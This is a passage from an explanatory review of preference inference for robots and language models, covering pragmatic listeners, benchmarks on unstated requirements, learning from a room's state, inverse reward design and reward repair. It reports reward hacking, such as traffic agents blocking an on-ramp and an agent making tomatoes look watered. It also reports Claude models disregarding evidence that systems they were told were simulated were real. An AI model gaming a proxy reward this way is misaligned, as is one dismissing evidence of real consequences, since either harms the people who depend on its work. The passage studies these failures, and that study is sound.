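| nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | 2.00 |
| "Go through the hall" | 0.257 | 0.699 | 0.044 | 0.90 |
| "I just cleaned the carpet" | 0.071 | 0.857 | 0.071 | 0.43 |
| both | 0.030 | 0.965 | 0.005 | 0.10 |

After the instruction alone, the robot would still cross the study carpet, because 0.90 is more than 0.5. After the remark, it would go the long way round.

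These numbers depend on the invented probabilities, but the remark carries over to new rooms for a more general reason. The evidence in an instruction depends on which routes were open when Ana gave it. In the earlier example, a chair blocked the living-room carpet, so the robot could not use the instruction to tell a fast Ana from a careful one. The remark is equally probable with or without the chair, so adding the remark to that example would raise the probability that Ana is careful from 0.422 to 0.898.

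The theory of Sumers and colleagues also predicts when a careful Ana should prefer the remark. Suppose the robot is a literal listener. It takes the remark to mean that wet wheels on a carpet are bad, so it rules out fast and quiet. It chooses routes by the Boltzmann formula with β = 3, the value they used for their listener. The instruction then earns 2.00 in the living room and 0.25 in the study, where it leaves the robot to pick at random. The remark earns 1.95 in the living room and 0.41 in the study. If the robot has only the living room to cross, Ana should give the instruction. If it must also cross the study on its own, the remark has the higher average, 1.18 compared with 1.13, so she should make the remark.

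The robot can't tell from the remark whether Ana cares about every carpet or only about one she has just cleaned. If the study carpet is old and dirty, she may want the robot to drive straight across it. But the word "just" suggests that her reason may stop applying after a while. If she had only told the robot to use the hall, it would have no hint of when to stop.

### Learning from free-form comments

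The guides in the mushroom experiment picked their messages from menus. In the earlier *Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback*, Sumers, Ho and colleagues (2020) let people write whatever they liked. They put 208 people in pairs to play ten rounds of a game. In each round, one player had eight seconds to steer a robot around a screen and collect coloured shapes without knowing what each was worth. The other player could see the values and sent comments afterwards.

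Only 6 per cent of rounds contained a statement of what the learner should have done, such as "Top left would have been better". Descriptions of what was valuable appeared in 34 per cent, mostly early on, and praise or criticism appeared in 63 per cent. Instructions were rare partly because naming the best set of objects is laborious, whereas a description such as "pink is good" is short and also helps in the next round.

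Sumers and colleagues wrote a program that splits each comment into a sentiment, represented by a positive or negative number, and the features it is about. "Good job" is about the objects the learner has just collected, "top left" about the objects in that corner, and "yellow is bad" about yellow. The program then uses Bayesian linear regression to estimate the feature values w, assuming that each sentiment equals f·w plus random noise, where f is the list of features the comment refers to.

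A second version, called pragmatic, added two assumptions about conversation. If a teacher named something without judging it, as in "pink circles", the program treated it as good. If a teacher didn't mention a feature, the program lowered its estimate of that feature's value. A third program, a small neural network, learned directly from the human games to predict the teacher's values.

Another 148 people each taught one of the three programs. Over ten rounds, the literal version earned 34.7 per cent of the highest possible score, the neural network 35.0 per cent and the pragmatic version 42.8 per cent. Human learners in the first experiment had earned 44.3 per cent, helped somewhat by seeing their score after each round. The two simple assumptions added about eight points, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 2.7 to 12.9. The second assumption suits a game with nine kinds of object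 better than a house, because Ana doesn't mention most of the things she values, and a robot that lowered its estimate of their value for that reason would soon do damage.

### What language models recover from short requests

The programs described so far had to learn what words mean from a few thousand examples or from rules that researchers wrote by hand. A large language model starts with broad knowledge of what people usually want, which should help it infer what they leave out, since people rarely state what they expect a listener to know already. *HEARSAYBENCH* (2026), a test of advice for people living under severe restrictions, adds that a request may hint at a constraint the person hasn't stated. For example, someone who asks about an elaborate way round a simple problem probably cannot use the obvious solution.

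Even a small model can infer much more than a request literally says if its designers set it up to do so. *AURA* (2026) tested 100 questions whose wording hides what the person needs to know. For instance, someone who asks where a colleague is may want to know whether the colleague is free. With GPT-4o mini, an older, cheap model, answers to the literal question covered 22 per cent of the hidden needs on average. An agent that could reason and look things up covered 73 per cent, and one that explicitly inferred the person's intent covered 80 per cent.

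Requests that involve action are harder. Sirdeshmukh and Wetter (2026), in *Implicit Intelligence*, gave 16 models 205 tasks on a simulated phone. In one, the user asked the agent to delete old documents to free up space, and would naturally expect it to spare active projects and files without a backup. An agent passed a task only if it met every unstated requirement. The best one, OpenAI's GPT-5.2-pro, passed 48.3 per cent of the tasks and met 72.7 per cent of the individual criteria on average. The pass rate is hard to generalise from because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept only tasks that at least one leading model had failed, the agents could not ask questions, and newer models have since replaced those tested. The failures they analysed are still instructive because the agents could have found the missing information. Often the agent acted at once without checking the calendar or the current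 settings.

Some more recent models still lose accuracy when they have to infer a preference from ordinary wording. In *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 65.6 per cent of 360 preference tasks right as originally worded, and 98.9 per cent when the requirements were explicit in a structured format. It evidently struggled to work out the requirements from the wording, since it reasoned almost perfectly once it had them. Anthropic's Claude 5 Sonnet scored 94.2 per cent on the original wording. In *AM-Bench* (2026), agents followed constraints less well when users had left them unclear, and seldom asked about them.

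Correct guesses about unstated requirements may also be unreliable. Yang, Shi and colleagues (2025) found in *What Prompts Don't Say* that models met requirements missing from the prompt 41.1 per cent of the time, but that prompts with missing requirements were twice as likely to give worse results when the model or wording changed. Stating every requirement did not reliably help, because requirements can conflict and the models could not follow them all.

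More evidence about the person helps, though less than one might expect. *CUPID* (2025) tested whether models could infer a user's preference from earlier conversations with that user, and none scored above 60 per cent on a measure that combines precision and completeness. Some errors came from applying a preference the user had expressed in a different context. Ana's robot would make the same mistake if it avoided an old, dirty carpet because she had once protected a clean one.

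*JARVIS-Bench* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 54 models on four to six weeks of daily logs from 42 people, who had also answered 100 multiple-choice questions about their preferences. The models averaged 34.8 per cent with no information about the person and 47.2 per cent with the full log, and the best reached 55.0 per cent. GPT-6 Astra reached 73.2 per cent when it also had a personal profile and a deliberately vague summary of the survey answers. About half of the logged events were synthetic and contained clues to the preferences that the researchers had planted, so scores would probably be lower with real logs alone. The benchmark also did not test friends or relatives, so it is unclear how much of the remaining gap anyone could close.

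One reason for the modest results may be that language models do not update their beliefs about a person as Bayes' rule requires. Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*. Their flight task was much like that of Lin and colleagues, except that the model sees which flights the user chose and gets no description of them. They compared the model's recommendations with those of an ideal Bayesian assistant. A small open model, Gemma 2 9B, agreed with the assistant at close to the chance rate of one in three. Agreement rose to 69 per cent after training on the user's true choices, and to 84 per cent after training on the assistant's recommendations, including its wrong guesses. The measure favours the model trained on the assistant's recommendations, but when that model erred, it also leaned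 towards the assistant's second choice, and its internal states contained a more accurate estimate of the user's preferences.

A robot can combine the language model's inferences with what it learns from demonstrations. In *Masked IRL* (2025), a robot learns its reward function from demonstrations that come with short instructions. The language model compares the two to work out what an ambiguous instruction refers to and which parts of the scene are irrelevant. The reward-learning program then ignores the irrelevant parts. If Ana said "Be careful" while steering the robot around the carpet, the route would help show what she wanted it to be careful about.

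## What the surroundings and the speaker add to the words

Even when Ana is not steering the robot, it can find context for her words. The house is one source, because the people who live there have already shaped it to suit themselves. Another is the speaker's usual way of talking. (Context also includes the moment at which an instruction arrives and, for a proxy reward, the environment its designer had in mind.)

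### An unbroken vase as evidence

In *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019) proposed that a robot should treat the state it finds a home in as evidence about what its owner wants. In their main example, Alice asks a robot to go to a purple door and forgets to mention the vase on the shortest path. The vase is still intact after people have been walking around the room for some time, so Alice has probably been taking care not to break it.

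Suppose a vase stands on the shortest way from Ana's kitchen to her desk. Walking straight through is worth 3 points to her but knocks the vase over, and walking round it is worth 2. If she cares about the vase, breaking it subtracts 3 points, so the straight way is worth 0. By the Boltzmann formula with β = 1, the probability that she walks round the vase on each trip is e² ÷ (e³ + e²) = 0.269 if she doesn't care about it and e² ÷ (e⁰ + e²) = 0.881 if she does. The robot starts out undecided about whether she cares, and it finds the vase intact.

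| Trips Ana has made | Chance of an intact vase if she doesn't care | Chance if she cares | Probability that she cares |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.269 | 0.881 | 0.766 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.683 | 0.972 |
| 10 | 0.000002 | 0.281 | over 0.999 |

Even if Ana cares about the vase, she would probably have broken it by accident within ten trips, but if she didn't care, she would almost certainly have broken it long before then. The intact vase is evidence that she cares only because it stood in her way. If it were in a corner that neither route touches, it would survive any number of trips whatever she wanted, and the probability that she cares would stay at 0.5.

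Shah and Krasheninnikov (2019), in *Learning preferences by looking at the world*, explain the idea in terms of effort. Apples do not get into a basket by themselves, so a full basket next to an apple tree suggests someone wants apples. Dust settles on a vase under almost any reward function, so a dusty vase gives little reason to think anyone likes dust.

### Simulating the past

The algorithm of Shah and colleagues, Reward Learning by Simulating the Past, does the same calculation for a whole range of reward functions. The reward is again a weighted sum of features, θ·f(s), where f(s) lists the features of state s, such as the number of broken vases. The robot has to find the weights θ. If Alice has been acting for T steps before the robot arrives, the probability of the state s₀ that it finds is

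p(s₀ | θ) = Σ p(s₋T) × Π π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)

where the sum runs over every trajectory of T steps that ends in s₀, and the product runs over the steps of that trajectory.

- p(s₋T) is the probability that the room was in state s₋T when Alice began.
- π(aₜ | sₜ, θ) is the probability that Alice takes action aₜ in state sₜ. It follows the Boltzmann formula, applied to one action at a time.
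- P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ) is the robot's model of the world, the probability that the action leads to the next state.

The algorithm searches for the weights θ that make the observed state s₀ most probable, with a prior that favours small weights. It starts with a guess at θ and calculates how likely each possible past is, given that guess and s₀. For each past, it then calculates how θ should change to make Alice's actions more probable, which is an ordinary inverse reinforcement learning problem. It averages these changes, counting likelier pasts more, then adjusts θ and repeats. Dynamic programming avoids the need to list the pasts one by one, but the algorithm still has to go through every possible state, so it suits only small worlds.

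The inferred reward is of little use alone because it usually ranks the observed state at or near the top, so a robot that maximised it would often do nothing. Shah and colleagues therefore add it to the reward that Alice specified, with a weight λ that sets the balance between the two.

### The gridworld tests

Shah and colleagues tested the method in small grid worlds where the specified reward leaves something out. They compared it with a robot that follows only the specified reward, one that is also penalized for any change to the room's features, and one that is penalized for making other states harder to reach.

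| Situation | Specified reward only | Penalty for change | Penalty for unreachable states | Inference from the state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vase on the shortest path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | succeeds |
| Fragile toy train moving along a track | fails | fails | succeeds | succeeds |
| Apples to pick, no task specified | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Train needs a battery, reward mentions the train | succeeds | only with a small penalty | only with a small penalty | succeeds |
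| Train needs a battery, reward omits the train | fails | fails | fails | succeeds |
| Vase far from Alice's usual path | fails | succeeds | succeeds | fails |

In the train world, the penalty for change makes the robot smash the train at once to keep it in the same place. With the batteries, both penalties count a helpful action as damage. The inferring robot saw that one of two batteries was gone and the train was still running, and concluded that Alice wanted it to run. It also concluded that she disliked batteries, because someone who wants to get rid of batteries leaves the room in almost the same state as someone who wants a working train.

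In the far-away case, the robot knew exactly where Alice had started. The vase was not on any route she would sensibly have taken from there, so the robot learned nothing about it and broke it. When Shah and colleagues told the robot only that she might have started anywhere, it considered routes on which she would have met the vase, and it avoided breaking the vase. In the first room, a robot that knew Alice's starting point had given carpets a small positive value, because most of her possible routes happened to cross them. This spurious preference disappeared when the robot did not know where she had started.

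### How long, and in what kind of world

The robot has to assume a value for T. If it assumes one trip when Ana has made three, it assigns a probability of only 0.766 to her caring about the vase, instead of 0.972. In the grid worlds, too small a T also left the robot unsure of Alice's reward function. With too large a T, it still learned what to avoid but became worse at inferring tasks, because if Alice had had a hundred steps and picked only two apples, she could not have wanted apples much. At worst, the robot did about as well as one that followed the specified reward alone. Shah and colleagues warn that this may not hold outside grid worlds, since people make long plans and a robot that assumes a short T would see only part of them.

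The method depends just as much on a correct model of the world. Suppose Ana knows that her vase is so heavy that it falls only one time in ten when she walks straight through. After three trips, finding it intact should raise the probability that she cares from 0.5 to only 0.505. A robot that believed the vase always fell would raise it to 0.972. The robot also can't learn how things break from a single look at a room. People also value some conditions that nobody worked to produce. Shah and colleagues mention the oxygen in the atmosphere, which their algorithm would give the robot no reason to protect.

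*Learning What To Do by Simulating the Past* (Lindner, Shah and colleagues, 2021) extended the method to worlds with too many states to list. Its program trains neural networks to step backwards in time from the observed state, predicting the last action and the state before it. It then simulates forwards from the imagined starting point and adjusts the reward until the forward and backward simulations match. The program no longer ties the start to a known moment, so T matters less, but errors build up with each backward step, so it went back ten steps at most.

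In a physics simulator, the program was given one state of a running robot balancing on its front leg and learned to balance that way fairly well, though it sometimes fell. But for running backwards, a much simpler method that only rewards states similar to the observed one scored 12,443 from a single state, while the full program scored 5,730. A policy trained on the true reward scored 13,361. The observed state also included the speed of every joint, which a robot can't get by looking at a tidy room. Lindner and colleagues still needed a simulator, found the backward models hard to train and assumed that only one person had shaped the world, whereas in a shared house the vase may be intact because Ana's flatmate loves it.

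In *Personalized Robotic Object Rearrangement from Scene Context*, Ramachandruni and Chernova (2025) had 72 online workers arrange household objects in pantries, fridges and other furniture on a screen, not in lived-in homes. Programs then had to put away further objects as the same person would. A program built on an early version of GPT-4 used both the person's earlier arrangements and the half-filled shelves, and it placed 59 per cent of the objects where the person had. The best program that used only an earlier arrangement managed 44 per cent, and the best that used only the current shelves managed 37 per cent. These results favour using both, but the programs also differed in other ways, and the weakest of these three did not use a large language model.

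A misplaced object, such as a mug that someone left in the fridge, could mislead the GPT-4 program. Collin and Ayub (2026), in *Abstention-Aware Personalized Object Rearrangement via Uncertainty-Guided LLM Assistance*, built a test that includes misplaced objects and objects that the robot should leave alone. They report that existing methods struggle with both. However, a language model generated the households, so the test cannot show how well a robot would interpret a real one.

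### Who is speaking

Ana's remark "I just cleaned the carpet" raised the probability that she is careful from 1/3 to 0.857, because she would seldom say it if she weren't careful. Her brother talks about housework all the time. If he would make the same remark with probability 0.6 when he is careful and 0.4 when he isn't, hearing it raises the probability that he is careful only to 0.429, and the robot would still cross the study carpet.

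Bila, Naszádi and colleagues (2026), in *When Contextual Inference Fails*, tested whether language models make this kind of adjustment. The model builds structures from coloured blocks on instructions from two speakers, Pragmatic Pia and Literal Lisa. Each gives 20 instructions, 12 of which leave out a colour or a number, as in "stack two blocks". The natural guess is that the missing colour or height matches the structure just built. This guess is always right for Pia but right for only four of Lisa's 12 incomplete instructions. After each attempt the model sees the structure the speaker intended, so it can learn that the guess is unreliable with Lisa.

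In the first experiment, the models rated their certainty from 1 to 4 after each structure and could not ask questions. In the second, they could ask one question per instruction. They earned 10 points for a correct structure, lost 10 for a wrong one and lost 5 for asking a question. The table shows results for the three models, which newer ones have since replaced. It covers only the incomplete instructions, except for the last column, which covers all instructions in the second experiment.

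| Model | Gaps filled from context, Pia | Gaps filled from context, Lisa | Certainty lower with Lisa by | Questions to Pia | Questions to Lisa | Correct structures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1 | 98% | 79% | 0.6 | 0.25 | 0 | 73.1% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.8% | 70% | 0.28 | 11.75 | 12 | 85.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 92.4% | 92.4% | 0.1 | 8.5 | 9.5 | 89.4% |

In the first experiment, all three models built more than 95 per cent of the fully specified structures correctly, with an average certainty above 3.85, whoever was speaking, so they evidently did not treat Lisa as unreliable in general. GPT-5.1 and Gemini became less likely to fill in details she left out, while Claude kept filling them in as before. That is not necessarily a mistake when the builder cannot ask, since any other single colour may be an even worse guess. But Claude's certainty should have fallen, and it hardly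 changed.

People adapted more than any of the models, showing a larger difference in certainty between Lisa's complete and incomplete instructions. Some people kept filling the gaps but with less certainty, while others began to guess. Mayn (2026), in *The Dynamics of Pragmatics*, reports that people's certainty fell over time with the less competent speaker and rose with the more competent one, though some people did not adapt at all. GPT-5.1 changed in much the same way, but Gemini kept treating the instructions as unreliable after it moved from Lisa to Pia, which few people did.

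*Listeners Adapt to Speakers' Pragmatic Competence*, by Naszádi, Mayn and colleagues, reports a similar result from an earlier experiment, in which 96 people used an ambiguous message to pick one of three shapes. When the speaker was literal, they mostly kept the reading that context suggested but grew less confident in it. This was sensible because that reading was still right two times in three. People may also adjust before getting any feedback. Mayn found that they took an ambiguous message more literally when they thought it came from a four-year-old or ChatGPT than from an adult.

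Under the second experiment's scoring, asking a question guarantees 10 − 5 = 5 points if the builder uses the answer correctly. A guess that is right with probability p earns 20p − 10 points on average, so asking is better whenever p is below 0.75. A builder that knew both speakers would ask Lisa about every gap and never ask Pia. It would earn 180 points on the 24 incomplete instructions, compared with 120 for always asking and 80 for always filling the gap from context.

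None of the models came close to this pattern. GPT-5.1 almost never asked, even though its certainty ratings had dropped the most with Lisa. Gemini asked both speakers about nearly every gap, and Claude asked Lisa only slightly more often than Pia. All three described Pia as easier to follow but did not identify why. They said that Lisa left out more information, when both speakers had left out the same amount.

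A builder would need few questions to tell the speakers apart, because each answer also shows whether its guess would have been right. Suppose it starts out thinking that a cooperative speaker and a literal one are equally likely, and expects to guess right 95 per cent of the time with the first and a third of the time with the second. Its first guess has a 64 per cent chance of being right, so it should ask. If the answer matches its guess, its guess about the next gap has a 79 per cent chance of being right, and it can stop asking. If the answer doesn't match, that chance is 38 per cent, and it should ask again.

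Human participants could also type questions, but they got no answers and faced no penalty for asking. Half of them asked at least once, and those who did asked about 37.1 per cent of Lisa's instructions and 27.5 per cent of Pia's. The models worked under different conditions, so the results can't be compared directly, but people did ask more often about Lisa's instructions, which were the ones that needed clarifying. The instructions were also short and artificial, and ordinary conversation has no fixed penalty for asking a question.

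### When the words and the surroundings disagree

People usually give a robot an instruction because they want something changed, but a reward function inferred from the state of a room favours leaving the room as it is. If Ana asks the robot to tidy her messy desk, the mess counts as evidence that she likes it that way, although she may have been too busy to clear it. Shah and colleagues added the inferred reward function to the one for the instruction, so the result depends on λ, the relative weight given to the two. They suggest separating the task a person was pursuing from the conditions she wanted to preserve along the way, so that the robot would clear the papers but keep the vase on the desk intact. Ideally, according to Shah and Krasheninnikov, the robot would notice the conflict and ask.

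Instructions can also describe the surroundings incorrectly. In four incidents assessed in Anthropic's September 2026 report *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, the instructions told Claude models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to real systems. The models tended to disregard or misread the evidence that the systems were real. When researchers replayed one incident with altered evidence, Claude Mythos 5 stopped only once that evidence was unambiguous.

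## Reading a designed reward function as evidence of intent

A robot can go wrong even when its owner has given it a reward function. Suppose Ana set up her robot in her previous flat, which had tiled floors. She gave it a proxy reward that counts only speed, watched it bring her coffee through the hall instead of by the slow detour, and kept the setting. In her new house, a robot that takes the proxy literally will drive across the carpet. But her choice of reward doesn't show whether she minds wheel marks, because the flat had no carpet and the speed-only setting worked there either way.

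In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) proposed that a robot should treat the reward function it is given as evidence about the true one, which captures what the designer wants. They assume that designers tend to choose reward functions that lead to behaviour that scores well on the true one in the environments they have in mind. The robot then infers which true reward functions would have made the given one a sensible choice for those environments.

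In Ana's old flat, there was no carpet to dirty and no child to wake, so the hall was worth 2 and the detour 1 under all three of her possible utility functions. At β = 1, the probability that she picks a proxy that sends the robot through the hall is e² ÷ (e² + e¹) = 0.731 under each function. The posterior therefore stays at 1/3 each for fast, careful and quiet, and the robot learns nothing about her preferences on carpets.

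### The probability of a proxy

The method assumes that a reward function is a weighted sum of features, w·φ(ξ), where φ(ξ) lists the features of a trajectory ξ, such as how many cells of grass it crosses. The probability that a designer writes a particular proxy is

P(w̃ | w, M̃) ∝ exp(β w·φ̃)

with these terms:

- w̃ is the set of weights in the proxy, and w is a candidate for the true weights.
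- M̃ is the training environment, meaning the world the designer had in mind, without any rewards attached.
- φ̃ is the average of the features along the trajectories that a robot would follow if it optimised w̃ in M̃.
- β measures how reliably the designer picks good proxies.

This is the Boltzmann formula again, with the robot's training behaviour as the designer's choice. The proxy affects the likelihood only through φ̃, so two proxies that produce the same behaviour in training count as the same evidence. If no trajectory in the training environment contains a feature, its weight doesn't affect the likelihood.

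The posterior is

P(w | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w) × exp(β w·φ̃) ÷ Z(w), where Z(w) = Σ exp(β w·φ̃′)

and the sum runs over every proxy the designer could have written, with φ̃′ as the behaviour that each would produce. With continuous weights, the sum becomes an integral.

### Two ways around the normalising constant

Z(w) differs between candidates, so the robot can't ignore it the way sampling methods ignore the normalising constant in Bayes' rule, which is the same for every candidate. If the robot left Z(w) out, a candidate that gives high scores to every trajectory would wrongly look probable. Each term of Z(w) corresponds to one possible proxy, and to compute it the robot has to solve a planning problem to find out what it would have done in training with that proxy. Six features whose weights could each take ten values would give a million proxies to plan for, and some of the paper's experiments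 used 50 features.

One approximation draws a random sample of proxies, plans once for each and sums over the sample. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that it helped to include the candidate itself among the proxies, which gives

Ẑ(w) = exp(β w·φ_w) + Σ exp(β w·φᵢ)

where φ_w is the behaviour that w would produce in training and φᵢ is the behaviour that the i-th sampled proxy would produce. (The published formula lacks the exponential in the first term, evidently a misprint.) The extra term ensures that the comparison includes some behaviour that is good by the candidate's own standard.

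The other approximation replaces the sum over proxies with a sum over trajectories:

Z(w) = (Σ exp(w·φ(ξ)))^β

This turns the problem into ordinary inverse reinforcement learning. The robot plans with the proxy in the training environment, computes the average features of its own behaviour, and then proceeds as if it had observed β expert demonstrations with those features. β is larger when the robot assumes the designer is more reliable.

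### Lava

In the paper's main example, an engineer called Alice programs a robot to reach a target quickly. She expects dirt paths and lawns, so her proxy rewards progress and penalises grass. The robot meets lava, which Alice never thought of. If it follows the proxy literally, it may drive into the lava.

A small version with invented numbers shows how the inference works. The robot loses 1 point for every step. On the training map, it can take an 8-step path along dirt or a 6-step shortcut with 4 steps on grass. Alice may want the robot to lose 1 extra point for each cell of grass, or she may not mind grass. Each cell of lava may be worth −3, 0 or +3 to her. That makes six candidate reward functions, all equally likely at the start.

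Alice writes a proxy that penalises grass, so the robot takes the dirt path. Suppose her only alternative was a proxy without the penalty, which would have sent the robot on a shortcut over the grass. If she dislikes grass, the dirt path is worth −8 to her and the shortcut −10, so at β = 1 she would choose the proxy with the penalty with probability 0.881. If she doesn't mind grass, the shortcut is worth −6 and that probability is 0.119. The robot therefore becomes 88 per cent sure that she dislikes grass. Neither route crosses lava, so the probability of each lava value stays at 1/3.

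On the new map, the straight way takes 6 steps, 2 of them on lava, and the way round takes 8 steps on dirt.

| Route | If lava is worth −3 | If lava is worth 0 | If lava is worth +3 | Average | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight through | −12 | −6 | 0 | −6 | −12 |
| Way round | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 | −8 |

A robot that maximises expected reward drives through the lava, just as a robot that takes the proxy reward literally would. Averaging over the posterior is the same as planning with the average weights, and the average lava weight here is 0, as it is in a proxy with no lava term. The robot's uncertainty therefore affects its plan only if its planning method accounts for the spread of possible rewards.

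### Planning for the worst case

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot draw a set of reward functions from the posterior and choose the trajectory whose lowest score is highest:

ξ* = the trajectory ξ that maximises min w·φ(ξ)

where the minimum runs over the sampled weights. The worst case is −8 for the way round and −12 for the straight way, so the robot goes round.

They also tried taking the minimum separately at each step, which is more pessimistic because a different reward function can apply to each cell. This worked substantially better in a preliminary comparison. They suggest that it works better with a rough sample of the posterior. One sampled function can score lava badly and another can score a different hazard badly, whereas the whole-trajectory version needs a single function that scores every hazard badly.

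Adding a constant to one of the possible reward functions can change the choice of a robot that plans for the worst case, but not of one that maximizes expected reward. If Ana is quiet, she values the carpet, hall and detour at 3, 0 and 1. Adding 5 to each number would not change her preferences. With the original numbers, the worst cases for the three routes are 0, 0 and 1, so the robot takes the detour. With the larger numbers, they are 0, 2 and 1, so it takes the hall. The planner therefore needs a reference point to set the zero for each reward function.

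One option is to score the starting state as zero under every candidate reward function, so that a very uncertain robot tends to stay where it is. Another is to score the average training behaviour as zero, so that the robot falls back on what it did in training. The second option worked best in the preliminary comparison, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between the training and test maps.

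The number of samples also affects what the robot does. After Ana redirected it to the hall, the robot gave quiet a probability of only 0.044. Ten samples from that posterior would miss quiet about 64 per cent of the time, and the robot would then take the hall. A hundred samples would almost always include quiet, and with the original numbers the robot would go back to the detour. Drawing more samples would therefore make the robot more cautious, even though its beliefs about Ana had not changed.

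### The Lavaland experiments

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues ran experiments with simulated designers on four versions of a grid-map task. The training maps were 70 per cent dirt and 30 per cent grass, and the test maps were 5 per cent lava, 66.5 per cent dirt and 28.5 per cent grass. They compared literal optimisation of the proxy with the two approximations of inverse reward design by measuring how often the robot entered a lava cell.

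| Version | What the robot perceives | Source of the trouble |
|---|---|---|
| Side effects | an indicator for each terrain, including lava | training gave no information about the weight on lava |
| Reward hacking | terrain indicators from two sensors that always agreed in training | lava looks like grass to one sensor and like the target to the other |
| Raw observations | 50 numbers per cell, whose distribution depends on the terrain | a formula fitted to dirt, grass and target gives lava an arbitrary score |
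| Classifier | the same 50 numbers, which a classifier sorts into dirt, grass or target | the classifier may label lava as the target |

In the two versions with raw observations or a classifier, the proxy reward was +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass, and the robot had no indicator for lava.

Robots that used inverse reward design reliably avoided lava in the two versions with terrain indicators. In the version with two sensors, they headed for a target that both sensors recognised. Results with raw observations were similar, which is more impressive because the robot had not been given the concept of lava. All methods did considerably worse with the classifier. A robot that took the reward literally had a fair chance of finding at least one lava cell that the classifier had labelled as the target. A robot that used inverse reward design had to explain behaviour based on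 the classifier's labels using a linear function of the raw numbers, and such a function fits those labels poorly.

These results are good evidence that the inference works when its assumptions hold. They don't show how much caution reduces the robot's performance on its task, because a robot that never moved would also avoid lava every time. Since a program wrote the proxies, the experiments also did not test whether real designers make the kind of mistakes that the formula assumes.

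### What the robot must already know

The method depends on an accurate record of the training environment. Suppose Ana's old flat did have a carpet, and she watched the robot cross it and was content. If each of the three routes had a proxy that led to it, she would have settled on the carpet route with probability 0.665 if she is fast or quiet, and 0.090 if she is careful. The probability that she is careful would then drop from 0.333 to 0.063. A robot would be too wary in the new house if it wrongly believed the old flat had no carpet, and too bold if it wrongly believed there was one. *Active Inverse Reward Design*, a 2018 follow-up, also takes as known the set of proxies the designer considered and a model of how the robot behaves when given each one.

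Some theoretical work needs no record of the training environment because it assumes less about how the proxy arose. Marklund and colleagues, for instance, assume only that the proxy is statistically independent of the environment the agent will face, given the true reward function. That assumption suits a general argument about catastrophe, but a robot can't use it to work out where to trust its proxy.

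The robot also needs features that can express what the designer cares about. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of terrain described by its red, green and blue values. Probably no weighted sum of three colours would give the right score to dirt, grass, lava and the target all at once, so the true reward function would be missing from the candidates. The follow-up allows any space of true reward functions over which the robot can do Bayesian inference, though the proxy remains linear. The formula also treats a designer's errors as random, so it does not describe a designer who overlooks the same kind of hazard every time.

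Caution can make the robot miss rewards even when all this is in order. If the unfamiliar terrain in the table had been worth +3 per cell, the robot would still have gone around it and given up 8 points. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that their robot would avoid a giant pot of gold as readily as lava. If the reference point is the starting state, the robot leaves that state only for a trajectory that every sampled reward function scores at least as high as staying put. In a house full of unfamiliar objects there may be no such trajectory, and Ana would get no coffee. The researchers expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will solve this problem.

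### Several proxies, and proxies that people repair

A designer can reduce the ambiguity by writing more than one proxy. In *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018), the designer writes a separate reward function for each training environment, without having to find one that works in all of them. The robot multiplies the likelihoods:

P(θ | θ̃₁, …, θ̃_N) ∝ P(θ) × Π P(θ̃ᵢ | θ, Mᵢ)

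where θ is the true set of weights and θ̃ᵢ is the proxy for environment Mᵢ. If Ana tuned the robot once in a flat with a carpet and once in a flat with a sleeping child, the two settings together could separate fast, careful and quiet. The multiplication assumes that she made each setting afresh. If she copied the first into the second flat, the robot would count the same evidence twice.

More recent work keeps the designer's function and corrects it. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, object that inverse reward design needs a proxy that already produces near-optimal behaviour in training. Their method writes the true reward as

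r(s, a, s′) = proxy(s, a, s′) + g(s, a, s′)

where s′ is the state that follows action a, and learns the correction g. It trains a policy on the current reward function, then asks a person to compare what that policy does with the behaviour of a reference policy, such as an older controller. It updates g and repeats.

If Ana prefers the hall to the carpet, that comparison alone does not determine whether the program should raise the hall's score or lower the carpet's. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add a penalty for changing the score of the trajectory the person preferred, so the program tends to lower the carpet's score. A second penalty discourages changes where the proxy already ranked the two trajectories correctly. Both penalties fade over time, in case the proxy scored something too low.

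They tested this on four tasks with known faults in the proxy. In the traffic task, the proxy rewarded average speed, and the automated cars learned to block a motorway on-ramp so that nobody could merge. In a simulation of diabetes treatment, the proxy gave more weight to the cost of treatment than to the patient's health. The other two tasks involved pandemic lockdowns and a grid world where an agent can make tomatoes look watered without watering them. Across three training runs per task, the repaired functions were well ahead after two updates on every task but traffic, and by the end they matched or beat every alternative, including a reward function learned from scratch. The method also worked with a randomly initialised reference policy.

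The comparisons came from a program that knew the true reward function and made Boltzmann errors, so human judges might give less useful answers. In the diabetes task, performance eventually got worse when training continued beyond the usual length, which suggests that the repaired function still had faults to exploit. Unlike inverse reward design, repair relies on letting the robot misbehave and having someone notice, which is reasonable in a simulator but doesn't help with lava that the simulator doesn't contain.

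Language models can now write reward functions as program code and revise them. Urgun and Gungor (2026), in *Large Language Model Guided Incentive Aware Reward Design*, criticised the usual method, in which the model receives only summary statistics from training. For teams of cooperating agents, they add a diagnostic program that measures which actions a candidate reward favours and how it divides credit among the agents. The language model then revises the code using those measurements. The final choice between candidates depends only on the score for the task itself, so the method assumes that somebody has already specified success correctly. It can improve the training signal for that goal, but it does not infer what the goal should be.

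### How often current agents pursue the score

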